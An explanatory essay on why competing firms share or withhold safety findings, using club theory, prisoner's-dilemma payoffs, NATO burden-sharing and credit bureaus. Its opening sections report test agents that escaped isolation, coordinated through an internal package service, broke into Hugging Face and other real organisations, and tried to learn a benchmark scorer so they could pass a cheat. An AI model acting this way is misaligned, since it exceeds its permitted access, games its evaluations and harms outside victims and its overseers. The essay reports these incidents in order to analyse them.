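# Sharing safety information among competitors: free-riding, reciprocity rules and club design

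## What a firm gains and loses by sharing safety information with rivals

A safety data exchange is a standing arrangement through which competing firms give each other information about failures, hazards and defences. Banks, drug companies and nuclear operators run such exchanges, and since 2025 so have several frontier AI developers (companies that train some of the most capable AI models). A firm usually gains more from hearing its rivals' findings than from telling them its own, so every member has a reason to take part without disclosing what it knows. The strength of that reason depends on how much a disclosure helps the firms that receive it and how much it harms the firm that makes it. An incident at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in the summer of 2026 gives unusually good evidence on both.

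### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a running copy of an AI model that uses software tools to work through a task over many steps. The test used ExploitGym, a collection of 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a known software weakness into a working attack. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both limits by using an internal service for installing software packages to leave each other messages and reach the internet.

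OpenAI let staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research examine the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports about 1,200 agents on the improvised message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. The investigators concluded from the agents' logged reasoning that the main aim was to find out how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked in order to trick it into passing a cheat.

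OpenAI's review identified causes that any developer could check for in its own systems. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI had software that reads agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not switched it on for these tests. OpenAI calculates that the current version would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI later found that models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it tested them with the instructions and software that surround them in ChatGPT.

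A rival that reads this can remove impossible tasks, or reward its agents for stopping when they meet one, and can extend its monitoring to internal tests. It learns this without having an accident of its own or doing the research, for which METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing credits.

OpenAI's rival Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, acted before any of this detail was public. On July 23, two days after OpenAI publicly took responsibility, Anthropic began to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It halted all such tests the same day. By the next day it had found, among 141,006 test runs, three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic reached two of the three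 victims, and neither had noticed. In August it found a fourth case, from January, and then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts without finding another as serious, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Meta confirmed a similar break-in on August 5 and, as the Chinese outlet Huxiu reported in *从OpenAI到Meta的连续“失控”* (2026), attributed it to the same testing problem that Anthropic had just disclosed.

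OpenAI's agents had exploited a previously unknown flaw, while the Claude models went through an internet connection that a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm had left open. OpenAI needed very few words in its July statement to show Anthropic where to look, but because the causes differed, the statement gave Anthropic no repair to copy. Anthropic might have found the break-ins anyway, but the oldest had by then gone unnoticed for about six months.

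### What disclosure cost OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16 the state sued OpenAI. It accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public and seeks court orders, restitution, the surrender of profits and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

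Some of the losses that follow a disclosure come from the accident itself. OpenAI paused some of its training and kept its largest planned run on hold, at what it calls significant cost, but it would have had the same reasons to do so if it had told nobody. Staying silent was also risky, because Hugging Face had announced the attack on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were behind it.

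The lawsuit is harder to classify. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state argues that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape in the weeks before the attack. OpenAI had conceded something close to this in August, when it wrote that one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May and that some early signals should have prompted a faster response. An opponent can use such an admission in court. But the state also faults OpenAI for disclosing too little. It alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and had made only 27 of them public. In *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, Smalley (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a challenge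 "identified by every major AI lab".

A lawyer at another developer could conclude from this that the firm should publish everything, or that it should withhold anything a prosecutor might quote. Withholding seems more likely when no outside victim is about to go public first.

Disclosure also puts a firm at a competitive disadvantage, and OpenAI took steps to limit this. It cited intellectual property when it restricted METR to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning and removed some figures. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI's technical report omitted the prompt its researchers had given the agents and contained no code, while Hugging Face's post-mortem did include code. The METR team wrote that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.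 They also admitted that, while drafting, they worried their report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and said this had influenced some of their judgement calls. Newton (2026) noted in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* that OpenAI was under no obligation to publish at this level of detail.

Acting on a rival's disclosure can lead a firm to discover failures of its own that carry legal risk if published. Anthropic discovered its own failures this way and chose to publish them. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* promptly described the possible consequences, including criminal liability under computer misuse laws and duties to notify data protection regulators.

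### Why both firms may keep quiet

A firm that receives safety information from rivals can avoid accidents and save itself research. The disclosure cost is what a firm loses by sharing a finding, through reduced competitive advantage, legal exposure or harm to its reputation.

A firm can also gain from sharing safety information through a safety spillover, the benefit it gets when a rival becomes safer, for example because one firm's accident harms the whole industry. If a Claude model had done serious damage, customers and legislators might well have turned against AI developers in general, so OpenAI had something to gain when Anthropic fixed the flaw. OpenAI's stated hope that its lessons would help the broader industry fits this motive and a wish for good publicity equally well.

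Suppose firms A and B each hold one safety finding the other lacks. A firm gains *b* from receiving the other's finding, loses *c* by disclosing its own, and gains *s* from the spillover that comes back to it when it shares. With illustrative values of 5 for *b*, 3 for *c* and 1 for *s*, a firm that shares and also receives ends up with 5 − 3 + 1 = 3. A firm that shares without receiving the other's finding ends up with −3 + 1 = −2.

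| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets −2, B gets 5 |
| **A withholds** | A gets 5, B gets −2 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If B shares, A gets 5 by withholding and 3 by sharing. If B withholds, A gets 0 by withholding and −2 by sharing. Withholding is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. Both therefore withhold and get 0, although each would get 3 if both shared. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

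The dilemma arises whenever the disclosure cost *c* lies between *s* and *b* + *s*, which here means between 1 and 6. Sharing changes a firm's own result by *s* − *c*, whatever the other firm does, so a firm withholds when the disclosure cost exceeds the spillover *s*. Yet both firms do better by sharing than by staying silent as long as *c* is less than *b* + *s*. If *c* is below 1, firms share without prompting. If it is above 6, they are better off if both stay silent, and no reciprocity rule will make an exchange worth joining. For example, a lawsuit that raised *c* from 3 to 7 would leave each firm at −1 even if both shared. Such an exchange would first have to lower the disclosure cost, for instance through legal protection or by removing commercially sensitive detail.

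OpenAI and Anthropic published anyway, which the table alone would not predict. Part of the explanation may be that disclosing these particular incidents did the companies little harm, or even helped them. Hugging Face had already gone public, and a company that expects exposure can gain by speaking early. Anthropic was under less pressure, since the victims it reached had noticed nothing, but it had to notify them. After July 21, disclosure also let it draw a flattering comparison, and it stressed that it had found its incidents through its own review. California's figures fit the table better. If they are right, OpenAI had published at most about a third of the incidents it knew of.

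### From public good to club good

Economists would call OpenAI's August report a public good, because one party can use it without leaving less for others and nobody can be kept from using it. Meta lost nothing when Anthropic read it, and a developer that had never published a safety finding could read it too. Public goods invite free-riding, which means benefiting from others' contributions while contributing little or nothing. In the table, the free-rider is the firm that gets 5.

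A private exchange changes one of those two properties. Members can all still use the same finding at once, but the exchange can shut out non-members with passwords, contracts and confidentiality rules, which makes the finding a club good. Disclosure also tends to do the firm less harm, because reporters and plaintiffs are not on the distribution list, though a subpoena may still reach the records.

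Sharing a safety finding only within a club wastes some of its value, because informing one more reader takes no extra work. A closed club of AI developers would not have informed Hugging Face or the testing firm whose environments had an open connection that the Claude models found. The argument for a club is that firms may share findings with its members that they would otherwise keep to themselves.

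The power to exclude also gives the exchange something to bargain with. Three tools recur in the industries where rivals have tried this.

A give-to-get rule, also called a reciprocity rule, lets a member receive information only if it supplies its own. In the table, this removes the two outcomes in which one firm shares and the other withholds. A firm that withholds now gets 0 instead of 5, and a firm that offers its finding no longer risks getting −2, leaving a choice between 3 and 0.

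That works only if the exchange can distinguish real contributions from empty ones. If a member can qualify by sharing something it loses nothing by revealing, it keeps the 5 and the original dilemma returns. This is hidden free-riding, which means formally meeting a contribution rule with material that is trivial, stripped of useful detail, duplicated or late. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages with high-level descriptions of a few incidents. This may illustrate the behavior, although the recipient was an authority rather than a rival. A contribution requirement, which is a stated minimum amount or quality of information that a member must supply, is meant to prevent hidden free-riding. Somebody then has to judge quality, and the judges may know less about the finding than the firm that supplied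 it.

Tiered membership gives different classes of member different dues, duties and access, so that firms with different values of *b* and *c* can stay in the same club. A developer that runs hundreds of thousands of tests will find more failures than a small one, and a quota that suits the large firm may drive the small one out. A separate theory covers how big a club should be and what happens when its members are unequal.

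### Sharing with rivals and reporting to an authority

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body through which six large AI companies exchange findings, distinguishes two terms that people often use interchangeably. Information sharing is continuous and usually voluntary, runs in several directions, and serves learning and prevention. Incident reporting is a one-way notice to an authority that a defined event has occurred. It is usually required by law and serves oversight. A near miss that falls short of the legal definition may never reach the authority, and the Forum argues that voluntary sharing suits such cases better. It also warns that sharing soon loses its value if firms fear it will lead to penalties, competitive disadvantage or liability, which in the table's terms is a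 warning about *c*. The Forum's members have an interest in this argument because they would bear the burden of any wider duty to report, but OpenAI's experience in the autumn lends it some support.

Unlike voluntary sharing between firms, a legal duty to report does not depend on reciprocity, because the state can punish silence. But a report to an authority helps rivals only if the authority passes the lesson on. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, found gaps in both reporting and sharing in the Hugging Face case. California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European Union's authorities, but EU rules do not require developers to share what they learn across the industry. Anthropic began its search because of a public statement. By then,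 both companies had belonged to the Forum's private exchange for more than a year, but Anthropic does not mention the exchange in its account of how the search began.

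## How club theory applies when members are unequal

The two firms in the earlier table held one finding each, so a fair swap was easy to define. AI developers are less evenly matched. A large developer may learn of ten failures in a year when a small competitor learns of none, and it then has little to gain from an exchange. Economists have described two ways such a group can turn out. Either the largest contributor leaves and the others follow, or it keeps sharing and the others free-ride.

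### Buchanan's two conditions

The American economist James Buchanan published his theory of clubs in 1965 to cover goods that fall between private goods, such as a sandwich, and goods that serve a whole population at once, such as national defence. The Fraser Institute's *Clubs and Externalities* (2023) explains the theory with a swimming pool. The members have to decide how big a pool to build and how many people to let in. They have to settle both together, because a bigger pool has room for more swimmers and is only affordable if enough people join.

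Suppose a pool of size *X* costs *C* a year and *s* members split the bill equally. Each member gets a benefit *B*, which rises with the size of the pool and, past some point, falls as more people join. Each wants *B* − *C*/*s* to be as large as possible. Two conditions follow:

- **How much to provide:** enlarge the pool until a little more of it costs as much as it is worth to all the members together, or *s* × ∂*B*/∂*X* = d*C*/d*X*.
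- **How many to admit:** let people in until the crowding that one more causes each member equals what each member saves in dues, or −∂*B*/∂*s* = *C*/*s*².

If a pool costs 12,000 a year, 30 members pay 400 each. A thirty-first member would lower each share to about 387, so the club should admit the newcomer if each existing member would pay less than about 13 a year to avoid the extra crowding.

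Buchanan assumed that all members have the same tastes and budgets, use the whole pool and pay the same fee. A club of AI developers does not meet these assumptions or his assumption about crowding.

### What limits a club that shares information

When a sixth firm reads a safety finding, the other five can use it exactly as before. The crowding term in the second condition is therefore zero, so a newcomer who pays anything makes the others better off, and the condition sets no upper limit on membership. (Some economists reserve the term "club good" for goods that get crowded, and so would exclude pay-per-view television.) Buchanan argues in *Which Goods Should Be Public?*, a book chapter hosted by Econlib, that when one person's use takes nothing from anyone else, there is no scarce supply to ration, and charging for use only creates inefficiency. If a finding is worth 1 to a firm and the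 club excludes that firm, the value of 1 is lost without benefiting anyone else.

Something else has to limit the size of the club, and the two candidates are leaks and rivalry. The risk of a leak depends mainly on how many members there are. If each reader has a 2% chance of letting a finding slip, independently of the others, the chance of a leak is about 8% with four readers and about 45% with thirty. The harm from rivalry depends on who the members are, because a firm loses little when a company in another line of business reads its findings but may lose a good deal when its closest competitor does. Both add to the contributor's disclosure cost. A newcomer to an information club therefore harms whoever has the most to disclose, whereas a newcomer to Buchanan's pool bothers every member about equally.

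### How a club of five unravels

Suppose five firms, A to E, produce 10, 6, 3, 1 and 0 findings a year. Each finding is worth 1 to each of the other four firms, and disclosing it lowers its owner's payoff by 0.5. The club has a give-to-get rule under which members must share all their findings to receive those of others. Firm E has none to share, but the club admits it anyway.

Firm A receives 10 findings and loses 0.5 on each of the 10 it discloses, for a net gain of 5. Firm E receives all 20 findings and loses nothing. The firm that supplies half the findings therefore gains the least from the club, but every firm gains and none has a reason to leave.

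Now let the disclosure cost rise to 1.2, perhaps because a court has ordered one member to produce its records.

| Firm | Findings | Net gain at cost 0.5 | Net gain at cost 1.2 | Net gain at cost 1.2 once A has left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | −2 | – |
| B | 6 | 11 | 6.8 | −3.2 |
| C | 3 | 15.5 | 13.4 | 3.4 |
| D | 1 | 18.5 | 17.8 | 7.8 |
| E | 0 | 20 | 20 | 10 |

Firm A now loses 2 by belonging, so it leaves and takes half the club's findings with it. Firm B netted 6.8 while A was a member, but now it receives only 4 findings, loses 7.2 by disclosing its own and nets −3.2. After B leaves, C receives one finding and loses 3.6 by disclosing its own, so it leaves too. D is then sharing its single finding with a firm that has none. This is unravelling, a chain of exits in which each departure makes membership a net loss for the next firm.

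Each of those findings was still worth 4 to the other firms and cost only 1.2 to disclose. The club produced a total gain of 56 with all five members, four of whom were content until A left, and it produces nothing after the exits.

A chain of departures may not start, and if it does, it may stop before the club collapses. A firm breaks even when the disclosure cost equals the number of findings it receives for each one it gives. For A that ratio is 10 to 10, so it stays as long as the cost is below 1. For B the ratio is 14 to 6, or about 2.3, while A is a member, and 4 to 6, or about 0.7, after A leaves. The club would therefore survive A's departure at a cost of 0.5, with fewer findings to share, but not at a cost of 1.2.

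This analysis assumes that members consider only a single year's gains. Firms that expect to deal with each other for decades may put up with a bad year, and the threat of expulsion can also hold a club together, as it does among nuclear operators.

### Paying the largest contributor, or restricting the readers

Firm A needs a payment of at least 2 to stay. If each of the other four firms pays A 1 a year in dues, A nets 2 and the others net 5.8, 12.4, 16.8 and 19. If A left, the others would get nothing.

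Unequal dues fit Buchanan's purpose, even though members pay an equal fee in his swimming pool example. According to *Retrospectives*, an article about him in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, he came up with the idea of clubs partly as a way to charge people individual prices for shared goods, so that each paid exactly as much as they wanted to.

The difficulty is agreeing on the sum. The other four gain 58 between them from A's presence, so A could ask for far more than 2, while they could offer barely 2. Each of the four would also like the other three to pay, which is free-riding again, now on dues instead of findings. But a club can check whether a member has paid much more easily than whether it has shared everything it knows, and it can exclude members that don't pay.

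A flat payment also gives A a reason to withhold findings, because once A has received its 4, each finding it secretly withholds saves it 1.2. The club could instead have each of the four readers pay the contributor 0.3 for every finding received, which adds up to 1.2 and exactly covers the disclosure cost. The five firms then net 7, 9.8, 11.9, 13.3 and 14. A slightly higher price would make disclosure profitable for every firm, but it would also reward hidden free-riding, such as splitting one finding into three. Buchanan's objection to user prices also applies, because a firm that values a finding at 0.2 will not pay 0.3 to read it.

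Tiered membership looks simpler, since no firm has to pay another. Suppose the club admits only A, B and C to the full exchange and leaves D and E outside. Whether A stays depends on whether its disclosure cost varies with the number of readers. If the cost of 1.2 per finding is 0.3 for each of four readers, it falls to 0.6 with two. Firm A then receives 9 findings, bears a disclosure cost of 6 and nets 3, while B and C net 9.4 and 14.2. The club survives with a total gain of 26.6, less than half of the 56 it could have had with all five firms inside. But if the cost is the same however many firms read the finding, as it may be with a lawsuit, excluding D and E leaves A worse off, because it loses D's one finding and nets −3.

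So a tier makes sense when the small firms are the source of the leaks or the rivalry. If they only contribute little, shutting them out punishes them without helping anyone. The threat of exclusion may be useful against a firm that is hiding its findings, but firm E has no findings, and a club cannot easily tell a firm with nothing to report from one that is hiding something.

### When the largest firm gives anyway

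Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, described the opposite outcome and called it the "exploitation" of the great by the small, though nobody forces the large member to contribute. It contributes because its own benefit from the result justifies the effort, and the small members stop contributing when they see that the job is done.

The argument holds only if the large firm gains from sharing its own findings, and a safety spillover provides that gain. Suppose firm A gains 0.6 for each finding it shares, because it has the most business to lose if an accident at any firm turns the public against the industry. The other firms gain only 0.1 for each finding they share. The disclosure cost is again 0.5, and there is no give-to-get rule.

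Firm A gains a net 0.1 from each finding it shares, so it shares all ten and gains 1 in total. Any other firm would lose 0.4 on each finding it shared, so Firms B to E share none but still receive all ten of A's. E, which does no safety research, gains ten times as much from the arrangement over the year as A does. Half the findings stay hidden, although sharing them would have done far more good than harm.

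Mancur Olson and the economist Richard Zeckhauser worked this out for countries in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), which uses the example of two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Each would buy some defence if it stood alone. Once they are allies, each benefits from the other's forces and can cut its own. Big Atlantis stops cutting when the two together have as much as it would have bought alone. That is already more than Little Atlantis wanted to pay for, so Little Atlantis buys nothing. The result is less stark when the model accounts for the extra money that free protection leaves a country to spend on everything, including defence, but the large country still pays a larger share of the cost than it gets of the benefits.

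Olson and Zeckhauser thought that nobody would believe a large member's threat to stop contributing. The large member would lose more than the small one if it stopped, and it does not have much to gain, since even a generous contribution from a small ally would add little.

The same weakness affects the give-to-get rule. Firm A's spillover comes from its rivals being safer, so A loses part of it whenever the club excludes a rival. If the 0.6 comes equally from four rivals, excluding one reduces it to 0.45. If the disclosure cost stays at 0.5 even with fewer readers, the spillover alone no longer gives A enough reason to share. Enforcing reciprocity against a firm like E could therefore turn A from a willing giver into a firm that shares only if the others do.

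### NATO as a test

Olson and Zeckhauser tested their theory on 14 members of NATO, the Western military alliance. They expected larger economies to spend a higher percentage of their income on defence. In 1964 the United States spent 9.0%, Germany 5.5% and Luxembourg 1.7%. The rank correlation between the size of an economy and its defence percentage was 0.49, where 1 means the rankings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. That is statistically significant at the 5% level, though with only 14 countries a few exceptions can weaken the correlation considerably. Portugal, for example, had the second-smallest economy but the second-highest percentage, 7.7%. It was using troops against the independence movement in Angola, which Olson and Zeckhauser gave as an example of military spending that serves a country's private ends as well as the alliance's.

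A further test supports the explanation better than the headline figure does. NATO paid for its shared supply depots and pipelines differently from its armies. Each ally covered an agreed percentage of every additional expense, so a small ally that wanted another pipeline could no longer wait for a large one to build it alone. The correlation here was −0.54, meaning that larger economies tended to give a *smaller* share of their income. Olson and Zeckhauser admitted that the smaller allies had other reasons to pay, because the facilities stood in continental Europe, brought money to the host countries and would eventually belong to them.

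NATO still uses a formula of this kind for its common funds. The United States pays about 14.9% of them, according to CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026). US spending on its own forces made up about 59% of allied defence spending in 2025, based on figures in *Defence Spending* (2026) from the Estonian think tank ICDS. American forces also do much outside NATO, so comparing the two percentages exaggerates the gap between these contributions to the alliance.

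Having each reader pay the contributor 0.3 per finding is a version of the same device, since the firms that benefit from one more finding cover its cost. Olson and Zeckhauser recommended changing incentives in this way. They thought American lectures about fairness would achieve little, because the small allies were only following their interests.

The main NATO result did not last. *NATO Burden Sharing 1999–2010* (Sandler and Shimizu, 2014) reviews the later tests. Several research teams found a link between size and defence percentage in the early 1960s, but almost none found it after 1966 or 1967. Sandler and Shimizu's own data showed almost no correlation from 1999 to 2009 and a significant one in 2010. When they used a wider measure that added peacekeeping and foreign aid, the pattern appeared from 2004.

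They attribute the change in the late 1960s to a shift in what NATO was producing. In the 1950s, NATO relied on the American threat to answer any Soviet attack with nuclear missiles, which protected every ally at once. The doctrine of flexible response, official from 1967, required conventional forces as well. A division on the German border protects Germany more than it protects Portugal, and an ally that wanted such protection had to pay for much of it.

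Other studies have found even less support for the size effect. Pedersen, Ohrt and Svendsen (2023) found no support for the claim that the size of a NATO member's economy determines its defence percentage, and concluded that benefits reserved for contributors reduce free-riding by small allies. Joshua Alley's *Reassessing the Public Goods Theory of Alliances* (2021) covered 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007. According to PoliSciData's summary, Alley found little evidence that members with a small share of the alliance's economic weight free-ride.

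In 2026 the ranking is almost reversed. NATO estimates reported by ICDS put Lithuania at 5.33% of national income, Estonia at 5.11%, Latvia at 4.92% and Poland at 4.68%, while the United States is between 3.0% and 3.5%. The countries nearest Russia also dominated the 2025 figures (Euronews, 2026). Olson and Zeckhauser did allow that a country on the enemy's border might value defence more, but a prediction based on economic size alone would have been badly wrong for the Baltic states.

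The mechanism seems sound to me only within limits that the NATO record itself marks out.

Small members stop contributing when the large member's effort covers them completely, but continue when their own effort gets them something that nobody else will supply. A small AI developer might report a failure because it wants the others' help fixing it, whatever the largest firm does.

### What decides between the two outcomes

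Both stories had the same five firms but differed in how the largest firm's disclosure cost compared with what it received in return. Let *c* be the disclosure cost per finding, *s* firm A's spillover per finding, and *r* the number of findings A receives for each one it gives. When all five firms take part, *r* is 1.

- If *c* is below *s*, firm A shares without any rule, and the others can live off it.
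- If *c* lies between *s* and *s* + *r*, firm A shares only if a working give-to-get rule brings it the others' findings in return.
- If *c* is above *s* + *r*, firm A leaves unless somebody pays it, and the others may follow.

With no spillover, A leaves as soon as the cost passes 1. A spillover of 0.6 raises that threshold to 1.6, so the club that fell apart at a cost of 1.2 would hold together, and A would net 4 instead of −2.

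Inequality can weaken or strengthen a firm's incentive to stay in the club. A firm that produces more of the findings has a lower *r*, so it gains less from reciprocity. If it also has a larger market share, it probably has a higher *s*, because it loses more from a scandal that hits the whole industry. A firm that does a lot of safety research but has few customers is therefore the most likely to leave.

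The benefits and risks of sharing also differ from one finding to the next. Disclosing a flaw in a widely used testing tool may do a developer little harm and make every rival safer, while disclosing how it missed warnings may bring a lawsuit. The same developer can share the first finding and withhold the second. California's allegation that OpenAI published only some of its incidents fits this kind of selective disclosure better than a general policy of openness or silence.

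### Models of competitors that share data

A small literature in machine learning examines when competing firms would pool their training data. The data are usually commercial, such as records of taxi trips, but the choice is similar to the one firms face about sharing safety information.

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023), in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, gave each firm a dataset of size *n* and let its production cost fall as *n* grows, according to *a* + *b*/*n*^β. A low β means a hard learning task, on which extra data stay useful for longer. A second parameter, γ, measures how similar the firms' products are, with values near 1 for close substitutes. When two firms compete by choosing how much to produce, a firm gains from pooling everything if

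(2 − γ)(*n*<sub>own</sub>^−β − *n*<sub>total</sub>^−β) > γ(*n*<sub>rival</sub>^−β − *n*<sub>own</sub>^−β).

The left side reflects what the firm saves by training on both datasets, and the right side reflects the cost advantage it gives up over its rival. A firm with less data than its rival has no advantage to lose, so it always wants to pool. The firm with more data agrees only if its rival contributes enough data.

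For the easiest learning task (β = 1), the condition is that the rival has more than √(γ/2) times as much data as the firm. If γ is 0.8, the threshold is 63%, so firm A, with 10 units of data, would refuse to share with firm B, which has 6. If their products were less alike (γ = 0.5), the threshold would fall to 50% and A would agree. A would also agree with γ at 0.8 if the task were harder (β = 0.5). Competition on price instead of quantity is fiercer and makes firms at least as reluctant to share.

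Tsoy and Konstantinov then let the two firms bargain over what fraction of its data each one shares. The smaller firm always shares all of its data. The larger firm shares almost all of its data with a rival of nearly the same size and almost none with a much smaller one. If A has 10 units of data and D has 1, with γ at 0.8 and β at 1, A shares about 0.13% of its data under their formula.

This reverses Olson's pattern, with the small firm giving everything and the large one almost nothing. It happens because the model has no safety spillover. A rival's improvement only ever hurts a firm, and the small firm gives its data in exchange for whatever it gets. In simulations with three and four firms, groups of sharers also shrank as products became more similar or the learning task became easier.

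Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, looked for an arrangement that a large firm would accept. In their model, customers choose between firms by the quality of the firms' predictions, so a firm can lose customers when its rivals improve. Their solution is graded access, in which a central body collects everyone's data and gives the largest firm all of it. Every other firm gets just enough for its accuracy to rise by the same percentage as the largest firm's. Relative market shares stay the same, and every firm's profits rise by the same percentage.

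It also removes the reason to hide data. A firm that declares less than it has gets less back, and if extra data bring diminishing returns, that loss outweighs the harm done to competitors. On Expedia hotel bookings, where returns did not diminish as consistently, a single firm could gain at most 0.04% by under-reporting, and two firms under-reporting at the same time could gain up to 1.4%. The arrangement raised profits by 8% in the worst case (two very unequal firms and an easy task) and by 68% in the best (several similar firms and a hard task).

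The example of the five firms shows how much this kind of fairness limits sharing. If accuracy follows the paper's illustrative curve, *n*/(*n* + 1), Firm A ends up with all 20 findings, while B goes from 6 to 8.8, C from 3 to about 3.7 and D from 1 to 1.1. (Fractions of a finding are meaningful only as proportions.) Firms A to D each gain just under 5% in accuracy, and E, which starts with no findings, gains nothing. Together the firms receive fewer than 14 of the 80 units of value that full sharing would deliver. That loss may be acceptable if it keeps a large firm in a pool of customer data, but with safety findings it means that the firms that know least about how their products fail learn almost nothing.

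Both models also treat every piece of data as interchangeable, which makes contributions easy to count, but safety findings differ in usefulness. OpenAI's July statement about the Hugging Face break-in was short, yet it was enough to send Anthropic to the right records. In *Cooperate to Compete*, Nguyen, Huynh and Pham (2026) similarly criticise earlier work on competitors that train models jointly for not working out how differences in the *kind* of data each firm holds affect its incentives. Colin-Mourre and colleagues rely on firms having to hand over whatever they declare, which stops a firm from claiming data it doesn't have but would not stop it from padding its total with worthless findings.

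All these examples fix the number of findings, but Buchanan's first condition concerns how much a club should produce. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one company that supplies a language model and several competing businesses that build on it. The businesses generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit. The supplier may spend less than that amount, because its negotiated fees do not cover all the benefit its safety work brings to others. A developer whose rivals get its findings for free is in a similar position, and paying it per finding would give it a reason to look for more. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors such as toxic answers or unqualified advice, but not catastrophic risks, where the gap between what a developer earns from safety work and what others gain from it could be much larger.

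## Credit bureaus: lenders must give data to get data

The models of competing firms that pool data assume that units of data are much alike, and loan records come close to fitting that assumption. A credit bureau collects these records from competing lenders, combines them into a file on each borrower and sells the file to lenders as a credit report. Lenders in the United States and several European countries have exchanged consumer records this way for decades. A lender usually has to supply its own records to see those of other lenders.

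A credit report can list only missed payments and defaults, or it can give a full record of what the borrower owes and has repaid. *Information Sharing in Credit Markets* (Jappelli and Pagano, 2000) reproduces a full report on a small Italian company. The report lists the instalments due and paid on each loan, the loan's guarantees, and any arrears over the past year. It also shows that the company had applied to three lenders in April 1999 and that two had already turned it down. At the time, a basic report cost about one dollar in the United Kingdom and two in Italy.

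### Why a rival wants the record

A lender that has dealt with a business for years knows whether it pays on time, but a rival lender doesn't, and some of the businesses that apply to the rival have been refused by their current lender. In *How Voluntary Information Sharing Systems Form*, Liberti, Sturgess and Sutherland (2021) studied the financing of trucks, copiers, farm machinery and other equipment for small American firms, where this was a serious obstacle. Until the PayNet bureau opened in 2001, these lenders regularly signed contracts without knowing whether the borrower had repaid similar debts. Only about 3% of borrowers left their lender in a given quarter, roughly half the rate among credit card customers.

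Suppose a lender must get back an average of 105 on each loan of 100 to cover its costs, and a fifth of applicants will never repay anything. If it cannot tell which ones, it must collect 105/0.8, or about 131, from each of the others. A sound business that can earn only 125 from a new truck will not borrow on those terms. Its existing lender knows that it is sound and can charge it up to 125 without any rival undercutting it, so keeping that information from rivals can earn the lender up to 20 per loan.

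Marco Pagano and Tullio Jappelli published the best-known model of why lenders would share information about their borrowers in 1993. As Karapetyan and Stacescu (2011) summarise it in *Information Sharing and Information Acquisition*, each lender knows everything about the borrowers in its own area and nothing about those who move in from elsewhere. Lenders that exchange records can lend safely to newcomers.

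The example can show the trade-off, though it is much simpler than their model. Two towns each have one lender and 800 sound borrowers, and a share *m* of each town's borrowers moves to the other. Without sharing, a lender earns 20 on each sound borrower who stayed, for a total of 16,000 × (1 − *m*). With sharing, it can serve the newcomers too and earns 16,000. Sharing therefore pays if the gain of 16,000 × *m* covers the cost of running the bureau.

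Suppose the shared files attract an outside bank that bids for the same borrowers, cutting the profit per loan from 20 to 15. A lender that shares then earns 12,000, which is more than 16,000 × (1 − *m*) only if more than a quarter of borrowers move. If competition cuts the profit to 5, more than three quarters would have to move.

In the model of Jappelli and Pagano (1991), an early version of the article, lenders gain more from sharing when borrowers move often and differ more from one another, when the credit market is large and when information technology improves. Lenders are less willing to share when they fear new entrants. Jappelli and Pagano found extensive sharing in Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, where households moved often and borrowed a lot, and very little in Belgium and Italy. The pattern fits the model, but these countries differ in many other ways, and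 a large credit market may be partly a result of sharing.

### How a bureau enforces reciprocity

A lender that can read its rivals' files without supplying its own gets the new customers and keeps its secrets. Every bureau therefore needs a give-to-get rule and some way to enforce it. The British finance industry set out its version in the Steering Committee on Reciprocity's *Principles of Reciprocity* (2018). The committee brings together trade associations and the main credit bureaus. Under its rules, enforcement runs as follows:

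1. The lender signs a contract with a bureau that binds it to the Principles. It must start supplying records on its own customers within three months of first using other lenders' records.
2. It sends the records in the bureau's format, usually at least once a month.
3. It monitors the accuracy and completeness of its own data and names a compliance officer. From time to time its chief executive or another senior officer has to confirm that it is following the rules.
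4. If somebody complains, the committee's chair asks the lender for a written reply within 28 days. An unresolved complaint goes to the full committee and then to mediation.
5. As a last resort, the committee asks the bureau to enforce the contract, which can mean cutting off the lender's access.

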